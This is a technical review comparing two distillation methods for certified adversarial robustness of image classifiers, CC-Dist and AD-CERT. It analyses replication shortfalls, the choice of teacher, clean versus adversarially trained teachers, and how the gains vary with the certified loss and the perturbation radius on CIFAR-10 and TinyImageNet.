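If CC-Dist had matched its original certified accuracy in the replication, AD-CERT's average lead would have been 0.46 points instead of 3.52, and close to zero on TinyImageNet. Repeated runs differ by a few tenths of a point, so chance cannot plausibly explain shortfalls of four points or more. At both small radii, the replicated CC-Dist also has lower certified accuracy than De Palma's CC-IBP networks, which had no teacher and averaged 63.51% and 26.45%.

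Standard accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack agree much better. On TinyImageNet, standard accuracy is 43.79% in the comparison and 43.86% in the original, and accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.66% and 32.30%. At 2/255, both measures are within 0.7 points of the original averages. The students in the comparison therefore seem to have learned about as much from their teachers as De Palma's students did. But the share of images that survive the attack and are not certified robust is 10.17% at 2/255, compared with 6.19% in the original, and 9.09% on TinyImageNet, compared with 4.69%. Any explanation has to show why the networks in the comparison are much harder to verify when they are about as accurate and as resistant to attack.

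### Differences between the setups

Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. They point out that the student's α and ℓ1 penalty match those in the original study, and conclude that the teacher is the main remaining difference. The perturbation radius also grows on the same schedule in both studies for the two benchmarks with large shortfalls, but the setups differ in several other ways.

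| Setting | Original study | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's initial weights | Scheme for certified training, which keeps IBP intervals small | Standard scheme (Kaiming uniform) |
| Teacher's ℓ1 penalty | 10⁻⁵ at 2/255, 5 × 10⁻⁵ on TinyImageNet | Not tuned for CC-Dist |
| Choice of teacher | Best of several, judged by the student | One teacher, not selected for CC-Dist |
| Attack radius, TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 2/255 |
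| Weight of the clean loss, TinyImageNet | Zero after the first epoch | 0.3 |
| Averaging of weights during training | None described | Yes |
| Batch normalisation statistics | From attacked images | From clean images, the library's usual practice |
| Verifier | OVAL, 600 seconds per image | α,β-CROWN, 400 seconds of branch-and-bound, 1,000 seconds in all |

Nobody has varied these settings one at a time, so every causal explanation is a hypothesis.

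The teacher is a plausible cause because the two studies used different teachers on both benchmarks with a large shortfall. Unlike AD-CERT, CC-Dist is sensitive to the scale of the teacher's features. Suppose one teacher has features twice as large as another's and last-layer weights half as large. Both give the same class probabilities, so switching between them would not change AD-CERT's distillation loss. In CC-Dist, a student at the same relative distance from its teacher would have four times the distillation loss with the larger features, so the same β would pull it toward the teacher much more strongly. De Palma found that raising β past an intermediate value at 2/255 lowers certified accuracy while standard accuracy and resistance to attacks keep rising. Too strong a pull could therefore make the student accurate but hard to verify. Whether the two sets of teachers differ in feature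 scale is unknown, although different ℓ1 penalties could have that effect.

De Palma's teachers may also compute functions that are easier for a certifiable student to copy, because they share the student's initialisation. Branch-and-bound certified 17.4% of the first 500 images for his TinyImageNet teacher, but only 1.2% for his CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255. Mao and colleagues report only that their verifier failed on the first ten images for the teachers in the library. If a network were certifiable on 17.4% of images, verification would fail on all of ten random images about 15% of the time, so this result does not establish that the library's TinyImageNet teacher is harder to verify than De Palma's.

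The wider attack and the clean loss can help explain the disagreement only on TinyImageNet, because on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 both groups attacked a region about twice as wide as the certified one and gave the clean loss no weight. The clean loss probably has a modest effect. When Melis and colleagues reduced its weight from 0.3 to 0.1 for AD-CERT, certified accuracy rose by 0.51 points. A similar gain for CC-Dist would explain an eighth of its shortfall.

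Mao and colleagues used both weight averaging and the library's batch normalisation to train an MTL-IBP network that reached 64.41% certified accuracy at 2/255, so neither prevents good results in general. Batch normalisation might still affect CC-Dist in particular, because its statistics set the scale of the activations that the distillation term compares.

A stricter time limit would hurt CC-Dist more than AD-CERT, since CC-Dist leaves more images for the search to settle. AD-CERT's verification results seem quite stable. Melis and colleagues report 65.20% certified accuracy at 2/255 in this comparison and 65.08% in their main results, with identical standard accuracy, so they probably verified the same network twice. De Palma has released sample students and teachers, so the verifier's effect on CC-Dist is easy to test. Running α,β-CROWN on one of his students, with the limits from the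 comparison, would show whether the verifier contributes to the shortfall. Training a new student from one of his teachers in the other library would test whether the teacher contributes.

The comparison also lacks a CC-IBP network trained without a teacher at the small radii. If such a network also certified about 60% of images at 2/255, the setup would be at fault rather than feature matching.

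### Other teachers and seeds at the larger radius

Melis and colleagues examined the choice of teacher, but only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained teachers with ordinary PGD training and with EDAC, a variant of adversarial training with an additional gradient step. Each teacher was trained on either the library's long schedule of 240 epochs or the 30-epoch schedule from De Palma's study.

| Teacher | Teacher's AA | Standard, AD-CERT | Standard, CC-Dist | Certified, AD-CERT | Certified, CC-Dist |
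|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, long | 35.93 | 53.17 | 52.35 | 35.21 | 33.75 |
| PGD, short | 42.55 | 53.90 | 54.44 | 35.61 | 34.81 |
| EDAC, long | 42.48 | 53.49 | 54.32 | 35.60 | 34.55 |
| EDAC, short | 41.99 | 53.69 | 54.33 | 35.84 | 34.68 |

AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.80 to 1.46 points higher than CC-Dist's with every teacher. CC-Dist depends more on the choice of teacher. Replacing the long PGD teacher with the short one raises CC-Dist's standard accuracy by 2.09 points and its certified accuracy by 1.06, compared with 0.73 and 0.40 for AD-CERT. With the short PGD teacher, which is the closest to the original setup, CC-Dist's certified accuracy of 34.81% is within De Palma's confidence interval.

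This supports the idea that an unsuitable teacher caused at least part of the shortfall elsewhere. At 8/255, the main comparison appears to have used the long EDAC teacher, since the figures are identical. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, it used the library's ready-made PGD teachers, and CC-Dist was never run with a short-schedule teacher.

The second check, the three-seed test at 8/255, provides the strongest evidence for AD-CERT over CC-Dist. CC-Dist's certified accuracy averaged 34.68%, with a spread of 0.32 points, against 35.78% for AD-CERT. This difference is too large to be due to chance. CC-Dist's accuracy under AutoAttack was also 1.08 points lower.

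CC-Dist's advantage in standard accuracy disappeared in that test, where it reached 53.73% against 53.76% for AD-CERT. De Palma's CC-Dist networks averaged 55.18% at this radius, and even his CC-IBP networks averaged 54.13%. The certified figures nearly agree at 8/255, but the replication did not reproduce the main benefit he found there.

Both checks provide limited evidence about the dispute because they use a radius of 8/255, where the certified shortfall is smallest. The bound weight there is also 0.5, so the IBP bounds strongly shape the student regardless of the teacher. At a bound weight of 0.01 or 0.005, a poor match between teacher and student could do much more damage. Certification time probably explains the choice of radius. Certifying an AD-CERT network took about 10 hours at 8/255, compared with 43 hours on TinyImageNet and 73 hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

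### Training costs

Once a teacher exists, neither AD-CERT nor CC-Dist is noticeably faster to train than the other. Melis and colleagues express the training time per batch in terms of T, the time for one ordinary training step, and M, the number of attack steps. MTL-IBP takes (M + 2)T, which is 10T with eight attack steps and 3T with one. AD-CERT adds one forward pass through the whole teacher, and CC-Dist adds one that stops before the last layer. On CIFAR-10, that layer has only 512 × 10 weights, so skipping it saves negligible time.

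The effort of finding a suitable teacher could matter more, since De Palma had to train several candidates. AD-CERT used ready-made teachers on most benchmarks, and its results at 8/255 varied less between teachers. But a laboratory without a ready-made teacher would need eight times as many epochs for the long CIFAR-10 schedule at 8/255 as for the short one.

### The experiment that would decide it

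In each group's own networks, the two methods seem to balance standard and certified accuracy differently. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is about 0.6 points above CC-Dist's average both at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, but its standard accuracy is 2.4 and 3.8 points lower, respectively. Given these results, most users would probably prefer CC-Dist, especially since AD-CERT's certified lead comes from single runs and a different verifier. But if CC-Dist loses four points of certified accuracy whenever someone trains it with an ordinary adversarial teacher, Melis and colleagues have found a practical weakness.

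Nobody seems to have published a reply or an independent replication since AD-CERT appeared in June 2026, and De Palma's revised paper does not cite it. To settle the question, someone would have to train networks with both losses on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, tune a teacher for each, repeat every run with several seeds, and certify them all with one verifier and one time limit. Training with CC-IBP and MTL-IBP without a teacher would show how much each teacher adds.

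The timings that Melis and colleagues give for AD-CERT imply that three seeds of both methods on both benchmarks would take about 37 days on part of one A100 GPU. Tuning, the runs without a teacher and the slower verification of CC-Dist would add to that. If CC-Dist then certified about 64% of images at 2/255, the choice between features and soft labels would depend on how much standard accuracy a user would give up to certify a few more images. If it stayed near 60% even with a teacher tuned for it, the original result would depend on some other part of De Palma's training code or on his verifier.

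## Whether the teacher must be adversarially trained

Although the two studies disagree about what the student should match, both recommend an adversarially trained teacher. Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about eleven times as long per batch as ordinary training, according to the formula of Melis and colleagues. A clean teacher, trained only on unperturbed images, avoids this extra time.

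Whether a clean teacher would suffice depends on why teachers help. One explanation is that adversarial training produces features that survive small changes to the pixels, and the student inherits them. If so, a clean teacher should help much less, or even do harm. The other explanation is that imitating any competent network regularises the student, giving it softer targets and keeping it from overfitting its training images. In that case, a clean teacher should work about as well.

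### A clean teacher for CC-Dist

CC-Dist uses the teacher's features only on unperturbed images, so the teacher's resistance to attacks never enters the loss directly. De Palma therefore checked whether it matters, using clean teachers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. He trained several with different ℓ1 penalties and reports the result for one of them (in per cent):

| Teacher | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|
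| None (CC-IBP) | 79.51 | 63.50 |
| Clean | 81.48 | 62.52 |
| Adversarially trained | 81.55 | 64.60 |

The clean teacher raised standard accuracy by 1.97 points, almost as much as the adversarially trained one (2.04 points). But it lowered certified accuracy by 0.98 points, while the adversarially trained teacher raised it by 1.10. De Palma concludes that a robust representation is a key requirement for successful distillation. The evidence for this is fairly good for certified accuracy, because the two students differ by 2.08 points, several times the usual variation between runs. This experiment gives no reason to prefer a robust teacher for standard accuracy.

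A clean teacher could do harm if its features depend on tiny changes in the image. Suppose, as a simplified example, that one feature is 1 when a faint pattern of strength 1/255 is present and 0 otherwise. Take two images that differ only in this pattern. Their boxes at 2/255 overlap, and the student's feature has a single value at any point in the overlap, so it must miss at least one of the two targets by 0.5 or more. The student must either match the feature poorly or become very sensitive to tiny changes, which makes it easier to attack and widens its bounds. Adversarial training discourages such features in the teacher, so this conflict arises less often for its student.

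The comparison has two weaknesses. De Palma reports a distillation weight of 2/w for the clean teacher, compared with 5/w in the main experiment, and changing this weight shifts the balance between standard and certified accuracy. He also doesn't report accuracy under AutoAttack for the clean teacher's student, so its lower certified accuracy could mean that attacks succeed on more images, or only that the verifier times out on more of them.

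### A clean teacher for AD-CERT

With soft labels the result was milder. Melis and colleagues replaced the teacher in AD-CERT with a clean one on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (figures in per cent):

| Method | Standard | AA | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT, adversarially trained teacher | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.85 |
| AD-CERT, clean teacher | 53.31 | 36.34 | 35.37 |
| CC-IBP, no teacher | 53.80 | 35.57 | 34.80 |

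Compared with CC-IBP, the adversarially trained teacher adds 1.05 points of certified accuracy and the clean teacher adds 0.57, about half as much. This fraction is very uncertain because each figure comes from one run. CC-IBP also mixes margins while AD-CERT mixes losses, so part of either gain may come from that difference and not from the teacher. MTL-IBP is the better baseline because it mixes losses too. Measured against its three-seed average, the clean teacher's gain would be 0.32 points, but MTL-IBP's certified accuracy varied too much between seeds for this comparison to be conclusive.

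Accuracy under AutoAttack varies less between runs and is more informative. The student trained with the clean teacher reaches 36.34%, about 70% of the way from MTL-IBP's three-seed average to AD-CERT's. So at this radius, soft labels seem to provide most of their benefit against attacks even without a robust teacher.

The student of the adversarially trained PGD teacher with the long training schedule scored 0.14 to 0.39 points below the clean teacher's student on all three measures. The differences are small, but adversarial training alone doesn't guarantee a better teacher.

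De Palma tested a clean teacher with features at the small radius, and Melis and colleagues tested one with soft labels at the large radius, so their results do not contradict each other. Neither study reports soft labels at the small radius or features at the large one. Soft labels may be safer because the student can reproduce a clean teacher's probabilities without copying its fragile features. The larger bound weight at 8/255 may also protect the student from an unsuitable teacher.

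### Giving the teacher the attacked image

If a robust teacher is useful because it copes with attacks, its features or probabilities at the attacked image might be useful too. Both studies tried using them, with the attack still aimed at the student. The table's third column gives the image that the teacher receives.

| Method | Radius | Teacher's input | Standard | AA | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
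| CC-Dist | 2/255 | Clean | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.60 |
| CC-Dist | 2/255 | Attacked | 81.39 | 70.16 | 64.15 |
| CC-Dist | 8/255 | Clean | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.52 |
| CC-Dist | 8/255 | Attacked | 55.64 | 36.84 | 35.04 |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | Clean | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.85 |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | Attacked | 51.79 | 35.84 | 35.03 |

The change makes little difference for CC-Dist. All three measures fall slightly at 2/255, while at 8/255 standard accuracy rises and certified accuracy falls. These differences are small enough that another run could reverse them. De Palma suggests that even a robust teacher has better features on clean images.

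AD-CERT loses more accuracy, 1.90 points standard and 0.82 points certified. Suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the clean image but 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on the attacked one. The student's target margin between the first two classes then shrinks from ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25, to ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. When the teacher is wrong on the attacked image, the target favours a wrong class. CC-Dist can partly correct for this because its classification loss still uses the correct label. Goldblum and colleagues had found similar harm when they gave attacked images to the teacher in ARD.

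An adversarially trained teacher therefore helps the student mostly through the features and probabilities it computes on clean images. The teacher's training matters because it shapes these features and probabilities, while the student learns to keep them stable from the attacks and bounds used in its own training.

### Distillation without a certified loss

Melis and colleagues also tried RSLAD and feature matching when they trained CIFAR-10 students without IBP bounds. All the students had adversarially trained teachers. The last row is CC-Dist with α = 0, where the student matches features at the attacked image and learns the correct label there. Results are in per cent.

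| Network | Standard, 2/255 | AA, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | AA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | 78.95 | 42.48 |
| Soft labels, clean images | 89.89 | 30.72 | 81.32 | 0.52 |
| Soft labels, attacked images | 88.64 | 73.62 | 77.08 | 41.64 |
| Soft labels, both (RSLAD) | 87.88 | 73.32 | 76.47 | 42.38 |
| Features, attacked images | 89.52 | 73.55 | 78.95 | 37.49 |

A student that matched a robust teacher only on clean images became more accurate than the teacher but lost over 41 points of accuracy under AutoAttack at both radii. Every student trained on attacked images came within about a point of the teacher's AutoAttack accuracy or exceeded it, except the feature-matching student at 8/255, which lost five points.

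By contrast, De Palma's clean-image feature matching did almost as well as the full CC-Dist loss at 2/255. The two results are compatible because his CC-IBP loss already trains the student on attacks and bounds, so the distillation term only needs to improve the features, which it can do from clean images.

The result holds less clearly at 8/255, where two versions with clean-image matching reached 55.47% and 54.71% standard accuracy and about 35.1% certified accuracy. CC-IBP without a teacher reached 54.46% standard and 35.42% certified accuracy. Both versions therefore gained some standard accuracy but showed no gain in certified accuracy.

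The experiments without bounds do not include a student trained to match a clean teacher on attacked images, or one trained on the same schedule without a teacher. They show that the student needs attacks or bounds in its own training, but not how much the teacher's robustness adds when the student has them.

### Imitation as a regulariser

Distillation can help even when the teacher has no obvious advantage over the student. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained students with exactly the same design as their teachers, and the students clearly outperformed them. DenseNet students reached error rates of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 15.5% on CIFAR-100. The improvement must come from how the teacher's outputs change training, because differences in size or training goal do not explain it.

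Furlanello and colleagues used two altered forms of distillation to test which part of the teacher's output matters. One keeps the correct label but weights each image by the teacher's highest class probability. If that probability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 for three images in a batch, their weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so images the teacher is less sure about count for less. The other shuffles the probabilities of all classes except the teacher's top choice, which removes information about which classes resemble each other. *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020) repeated such tests on CIFAR-10 and found that weighting by confidence alone beat ordinary training. Some of the benefit of a teacher can therefore come from its confidence in each image rather than from what it has learned about similarities between classes.

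Self-distillation also helps adversarial training, which is prone to robust overfitting. After a certain point, further training lowers accuracy on attacked test images even as the network keeps improving on its training images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, used distillation to smooth the network's class scores and reduce this effect. They combined a robust teacher of the same design, a clean teacher, and weight averaging during training. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) later showed that the robust teacher alone was enough when its settings were well chosen.

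Overfitting in the teacher might also explain the poor result with the long PGD schedule. That teacher had higher standard accuracy than the short-schedule one (78.71% against 76.14%) but much lower accuracy under AutoAttack, which is the usual pattern of robust overfitting. An overfitted network tends to be very confident on its training images, so its soft labels for them are close to hard labels. If that happened here, AD-CERT with that teacher would be nearly the same as MTL-IBP.

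Regularisation is therefore a plausible cause of part of the gain in certified training, but it does not easily explain De Palma's clean-teacher result. Regularisation alone should not raise certified accuracy with one teacher and lower it with another while standard accuracy stays the same, so something about the features must matter in that case.

### Separating softness from robustness

Replacing a clean teacher with a robust one changes both the features the teacher has learned and the softness of its labels. According to *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), robust networks tend to give smoother and better-calibrated probabilities. A robust teacher may therefore help because its labels are softer, regardless of what it has learned about stable features.

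A fair test would hold softness constant. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and it is about 0.80 for a robust teacher that gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Label smoothing can reach the same entropy without any teacher. In the form given by *Measuring and Mitigating Local Instability in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), it mixes the correct label with equal probabilities for all K classes:

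smoothed label = (1 − s) · correct label + s/K

With three classes, s = 0.435 gives an entropy of about 0.80. A temperature of 3 can also soften a clean teacher with probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, bringing its entropy to about 0.81. Each row of the table below could serve as the target in the teacher term of AD-CERT, with everything else unchanged.

| Source of the target | Example |
|---|---|
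| Correct label (MTL-IBP) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.710, 0.145, 0.145 |
| Robust teacher, wrong classes shuffled | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Clean teacher, softened | 0.704, 0.175, 0.121 |
| Robust teacher | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |

If label smoothing did as well as the robust teacher, soft labels would explain the whole gain and AD-CERT would not need a teacher. If the shuffled labels did better than label smoothing, the way the teacher's confidence varies from image to image would matter. If the unshuffled labels did better than the shuffled ones, that would suggest that the teacher's knowledge of which classes resemble each other helps. The results would support adversarial training in particular only if the robust teacher did better than the softened clean teacher.

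Running three seeds for each row at 8/255 would take about nine days on part of an A100, based on the times Melis and colleagues report. The test should also cover 2/255, where De Palma found that a clean teacher did harm, although certification there takes about seven times as long.

Feature matching has no direct counterpart to softness, so CC-Dist needs a different control. A network trained with CC-IBP could teach a second CC-IBP network of the same design, as in born-again training. Neither study reports this experiment. If the student gained as much from this teacher as from an adversarially trained one, that would be strong evidence that the gain comes from regularisation. The clean teacher's features should also be rescaled to the same typical size as the robust teacher's, so that the same β has an equally strong effect with both.

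### Larger teachers

Almost all the teachers in both studies have the same architecture as their students. The exception is De Palma's PreActResNet18 teacher for a CNN-7 student on TinyImageNet. Its student did worse on both measures than the CNN-7 teacher's student, even though the PreActResNet18 teacher was larger and more robust, with 39.98% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack compared with 36.07%. This result fits poorly with a simple version of the robust-features explanation, in which a more robust teacher should always be better.

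De Palma's experiment was preliminary, and he trained the larger teachers only briefly. He tried several of them and reports only the student with the highest standard accuracy, so another student may have had better certified accuracy. This one failed attempt is weak evidence against his hope that teachers with more capacity will bring further progress.

Soft labels would make larger teachers easier to use, because the teacher and student need the same classes but not the same number of features. But *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) reports a possible problem from ordinary distillation, where larger teachers gave less varied probabilities to the wrong classes but ranked them much as smaller teachers did. The illustration uses clean teachers and one image from each dataset, so the pattern may not hold for robust teachers.

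If it does, changing the temperature would be only a partial remedy. Suppose a small teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a larger one gives 0.7, 0.16 and 0.14. The margin between the two wrong classes is 0.69 for the small teacher and 0.13 for the large one. Dividing the large teacher's scores by a temperature of about 0.19 would restore the margin of 0.69, but it would also raise the correct class's margin over the second class from 1.48 to about 7.7. The target would then be almost a hard label, without most of the softness that may be helping AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues did not test a larger teacher, so whether AD-CERT would benefit from one is unknown.

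## How the gain depends on the certified loss and the perturbation size

CC-Dist adds a teacher to one certified loss, CC-IBP. If the gain comes from the teacher's features, they should help with other certified losses too. De Palma tested this with SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R and found similar gains at the small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gains in certified accuracy disappear and the gains in standard accuracy shrink.

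### Three more losses with a teacher

Each new loss is the original loss plus β times a distance between the student's features and the teacher's clean features. The distance depends on which bounds the original loss already computes.

SABR-Dist: L(−z_low over the small box, y) + β R_ver over the small box

SABR runs IBP over a small box around the attacked image, and this pass computes intervals for the features before it computes the margins. SABR-Dist reuses these feature intervals, so it needs no second IBP pass. Its teacher term goes from R_adv at α = 0 to R_ver over the whole region at α = 1.

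Even at the same α, SABR-Dist and CC-Dist can produce different intervals. For example, suppose α is 0.1 and a feature is ReLU(2u), where u ranges from −1 to 1 over the full box and is −0.5 at the attacked image. CC-Dist mixes the feature's value at the attacked image, 0, with the IBP interval [0, 2] and gets [0, 0.2]. SABR-Dist covers only u from −0.6 to −0.4, where the ReLU outputs 0, and gets [0, 0]. If the teacher's feature is also 0, CC-Dist still penalises the student for values the feature could take elsewhere in the box, while SABR-Dist does not.

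MTL-Dist: (1 − α) L_adv + α L_ver + β R(α)

De Palma reuses the teacher term from CC-Dist in MTL-Dist because MTL-IBP is so similar to CC-IBP. But the lemma that links R(α) to CC-IBP does not apply to MTL-IBP, because MTL-IBP computes one loss from the attacked features and another from the full IBP intervals, and neither uses the mixed intervals. Using the same α in both parts of MTL-Dist is therefore only a convenience.

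IBP-R-Dist: L_adv + λ Σ u·|l| + β R_adv

The classification loss and the teacher term use only the attacked image, and the bounds affect training only through the penalty on loose ReLUs. Because IBP-R is not an expressive loss, this version tests whether distillation can help without one.

### Similar gains at the small radii

De Palma trained four networks with each loss, with and without a teacher. The table gives the average gains from the teacher in percentage points and includes the six-run averages for CC-IBP for comparison. The last column is the certified accuracy with the teacher, in per cent.

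| Benchmark | Base loss | Standard gain | AA gain | Certified gain | Certified, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 1.76 | 1.59 | 0.92 | 64.43 |
| | SABR | 1.84 | 1.84 | 0.79 | 64.33 |
| | MTL-IBP | 1.82 | 1.80 | 0.88 | 64.09 |
| | IBP-R | 1.41 | 1.45 | 0.90 | 61.74 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 2.55 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 27.61 |
| | SABR | 2.79 | 2.55 | 0.85 | 27.31 |
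| | MTL-IBP | 2.65 | 2.37 | 0.89 | 27.26 |
| | IBP-R | 3.09 | 2.56 | 1.07 | 27.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 1.05 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 35.05 |
| | SABR | 0.80 | 0.13 | −0.05 | 35.11 |
| | MTL-IBP | 0.64 | 0.07 | −0.11 | 34.95 |

De Palma calls a gain significant if the 95% confidence intervals with and without the teacher do not overlap. At the small radii, every gain in standard accuracy and in accuracy under AutoAttack is significant. Among the three new losses, only MTL-Dist has significant gains in certified accuracy, because its results vary less between runs. Its gains are similar in size to those of SABR and IBP-R.

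The test is strict, since two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real. For independent runs, the margin of error on a difference is roughly the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For SABR at 2/255, that margin is √(0.61² + 0.46²) ≈ 0.76, just below the gain of 0.79. IBP-R's certified gains also exceed their margins on both benchmarks, but SABR's gain on TinyImageNet is slightly below its margin (0.85 against 0.92). So the teacher probably adds about a point of certified accuracy with every loss, though the evidence is weakest for SABR.

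For every certified loss, certified accuracy rises by only a third to three-fifths as much as accuracy under AutoAttack. The teacher therefore also increases the number of images that the network classifies correctly under AutoAttack but without a proof of robustness.

A teacher does not make up for a weak certified loss. At 2/255, IBP-R-Dist certifies 61.74% of images, fewer than CC-IBP does without a teacher (63.51%). On TinyImageNet, where IBP-R is nearly as good as the other losses without a teacher, IBP-R-Dist has the highest standard accuracy (44.19%).

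The comparison is cleanest for SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255, where De Palma kept α the same with and without the teacher, used the teacher he had chosen for CC-Dist, and varied only β. On TinyImageNet he tuned the weight on the bounds separately with and without the teacher, and it was higher with the teacher for every loss. SABR's α rose from 0.004 to 0.005, MTL-IBP's rose from 0.002 to 0.003, and IBP-R's λ doubled. A higher weight on the bounds usually lowers standard accuracy, so part of the teacher's benefit may have gone toward making the networks easier to verify. At equal weights, the gain in standard accuracy would probably be larger and the certified gain smaller, as happened with CC-Dist when he used CC-IBP's α.

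At 8/255, neither SABR nor MTL-IBP gains significantly on any measure, and both lose a little certified accuracy. Only CC-Dist's gain in standard accuracy is clear. De Palma tried various teachers at this radius, so a badly chosen teacher probably doesn't explain the weak results. He left out IBP-R, which does much worse than the other losses at this radius, with 27.55% certified accuracy in earlier work.

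### What a bound weight of 0.01 does

SABR-Dist and MTL-Dist, like CC-Dist, use a much smaller bound weight α at the small radii than at 8/255. For SABR-Dist, De Palma set α to 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255. For MTL-Dist, the values were 0.004 and 0.5.

At the small radii, then, the student trains much as its teacher did, mostly on attacked images. But a weight of 0.01 on the IBP bounds still matters, because they can be very loose. Suppose there are two classes, the margin at the attacked image is 1 and the IBP lower bound is −50. With α = 0.01, CC-IBP's mixed margin is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, and the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.48. Applied throughout training, this small weight raises the share of the first 500 test images that a verifier can certify from 1.2% for the teacher to 64.4% for the student.

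With α = 0.5, the same network would have a mixed margin of −24.5 and a loss of about 24.5. Training would then have to tighten the bounds first, and the student could learn from its teacher only what is compatible with tight intervals.

### Attacked features against interval bounds

If the bounds matter so much more at 8/255, a teacher term built on them might work better there. De Palma's variants that match only the attacked features (CC-Dist₀) or only the full IBP intervals (CC-Dist₁) provide a test. At 2/255, CC-Dist₀ beat CC-Dist₁ by 1.90 points of standard accuracy and 0.29 points of certified accuracy. At 8/255 the order reversed (single runs, in per cent, with w for the number of features):

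| Teacher term | β | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked features (CC-Dist₀) | 5/w | 55.63 | 35.08 |
| IBP intervals (CC-Dist₁) | 5/w | 55.91 | 35.35 |
| Attacked features (CC-Dist₀) | 2/w | 54.65 | 35.46 |
| IBP intervals (CC-Dist₁) | 2/w | 54.87 | 35.55 |
| Mixed intervals (CC-Dist) | 5/w | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| None (CC-IBP) | 0 | 54.46 | 35.42 |

CC-Dist₁ leads at both values of β, but by less than 0.3 points. Across the six repetitions of CC-Dist at this radius, the standard deviation is about a quarter of a point for standard accuracy and half a point for certified accuracy, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The difference in standard accuracy at 2/255 is far too large to be due to chance.

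CC-Dist₁ probably does badly at 2/255 because its intervals are too wide. The CC-IBP loss allows wide intervals at α = 0.01, and R_ver grows with the square of their width. If the intervals were a hundred times as wide as the typical distance between the student's and the teacher's features, R_ver would be about ten thousand times R_adv. De Palma had to reduce β by exactly that factor. With such a small β, an ordinary difference between the student's and the teacher's features adds little to the training loss, which would explain why standard accuracy rose by only 0.33 points. At 8/255 the classification loss keeps the intervals narrow, and the usual β works.

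De Palma expects CC-Dist₀ to be a good alternative on TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, where α is also small. He did not run it on either dataset, but IBP-R-Dist has the same teacher term and did well on TinyImageNet, which supports his expectation somewhat.

### A stronger pull towards the teacher

De Palma also varied β while keeping the rest of CC-Dist fixed. At 2/255, standard accuracy and resistance to attacks kept rising with β, while certified accuracy peaked at an intermediate value and then fell. When he certified the networks with CROWN and IBP alone, the peak came at a smaller β than with branch-and-bound. Like lowering α, raising β makes the student more accurate but eventually too hard to verify. A β smaller than 5/w is probably better for someone without the compute to run branch-and-bound.

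At 8/255, only intermediate values of β improved standard accuracy. One possible reason is that at α = 0.5 the teacher term also penalises wide intervals, so a large β tightens the bounds further and lowers accuracy. This is probably not the whole reason, because CC-Dist₀ has no such penalty and it also gained the most standard accuracy at 5/w, among the values De Palma tried. Another possible reason is that the student cannot copy more of the teacher's features while keeping its bounds tight.

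Melis and colleagues obtained similar curves for AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, where they trained networks at eight values of α between 0.05 and 0.0005. As α fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose, while certified accuracy improved up to a point and then dropped sharply. Melis and colleagues conclude that the soft-label term plays the same role as the ordinary attack term in earlier mixed losses, which seems right.

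But we learn little from their experiment about how strongly the teacher should influence the student. Across the range, the teacher's weight of 1 − α rises only from 0.95 to 0.9995, while the weight of the bounds falls by a factor of 100, so almost all of the change along the curve is due to the bounds. CC-Dist's β allows a separate test of the teacher, but AD-CERT has no equivalent setting. That makes AD-CERT easier to tune, but increasing its teacher's weight also reduces the weight of the bounds.

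### Explanations for the weak gain at 8/255

De Palma offers two explanations. One is that the student and teacher differ more at 8/255, where the teacher has 78.16% standard accuracy and the student 55.13%. That gap is 23 points, compared with 7 points at 2/255. A student that differs this much from its teacher may be unable to use what the teacher has learned.

The results on ImageNet64 are hard to reconcile with this. The student there has 28.17% standard accuracy and its teacher 40.30%, so it reaches about 70% of the teacher's accuracy, the same proportion as at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, it trails the teacher by 7.5 points, compared with 4.8 at 8/255. Yet distillation significantly improved both standard and certified accuracy on ImageNet64. But accuracy is a crude measure of how similar the two networks are. The distance between their features would be a better one, but De Palma does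 not report it.

His other explanation is that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius. Their certified accuracies there are indeed close. The plain IBP network of Mao and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 35.28% and CC-Dist averages 35.05%, although CC-Dist's standard accuracy is almost seven points higher. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, has a certified accuracy about five points higher than either.

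The limit is unlikely to apply to every ReLU network. The teacher is also a ReLU network, and it withstands AutoAttack on 41.62% of images, though stronger attacks might lower that figure. A limit on ReLU networks with tight IBP bounds is more plausible. A better verifier would not help CC-Dist much at 8/255, where only 1.35% of images survive AutoAttack but have no proof of robustness, compared with 6.19% at 2/255. A substantial certified gain therefore requires a more robust student, but the teacher raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.34 points, well within the variation between runs.

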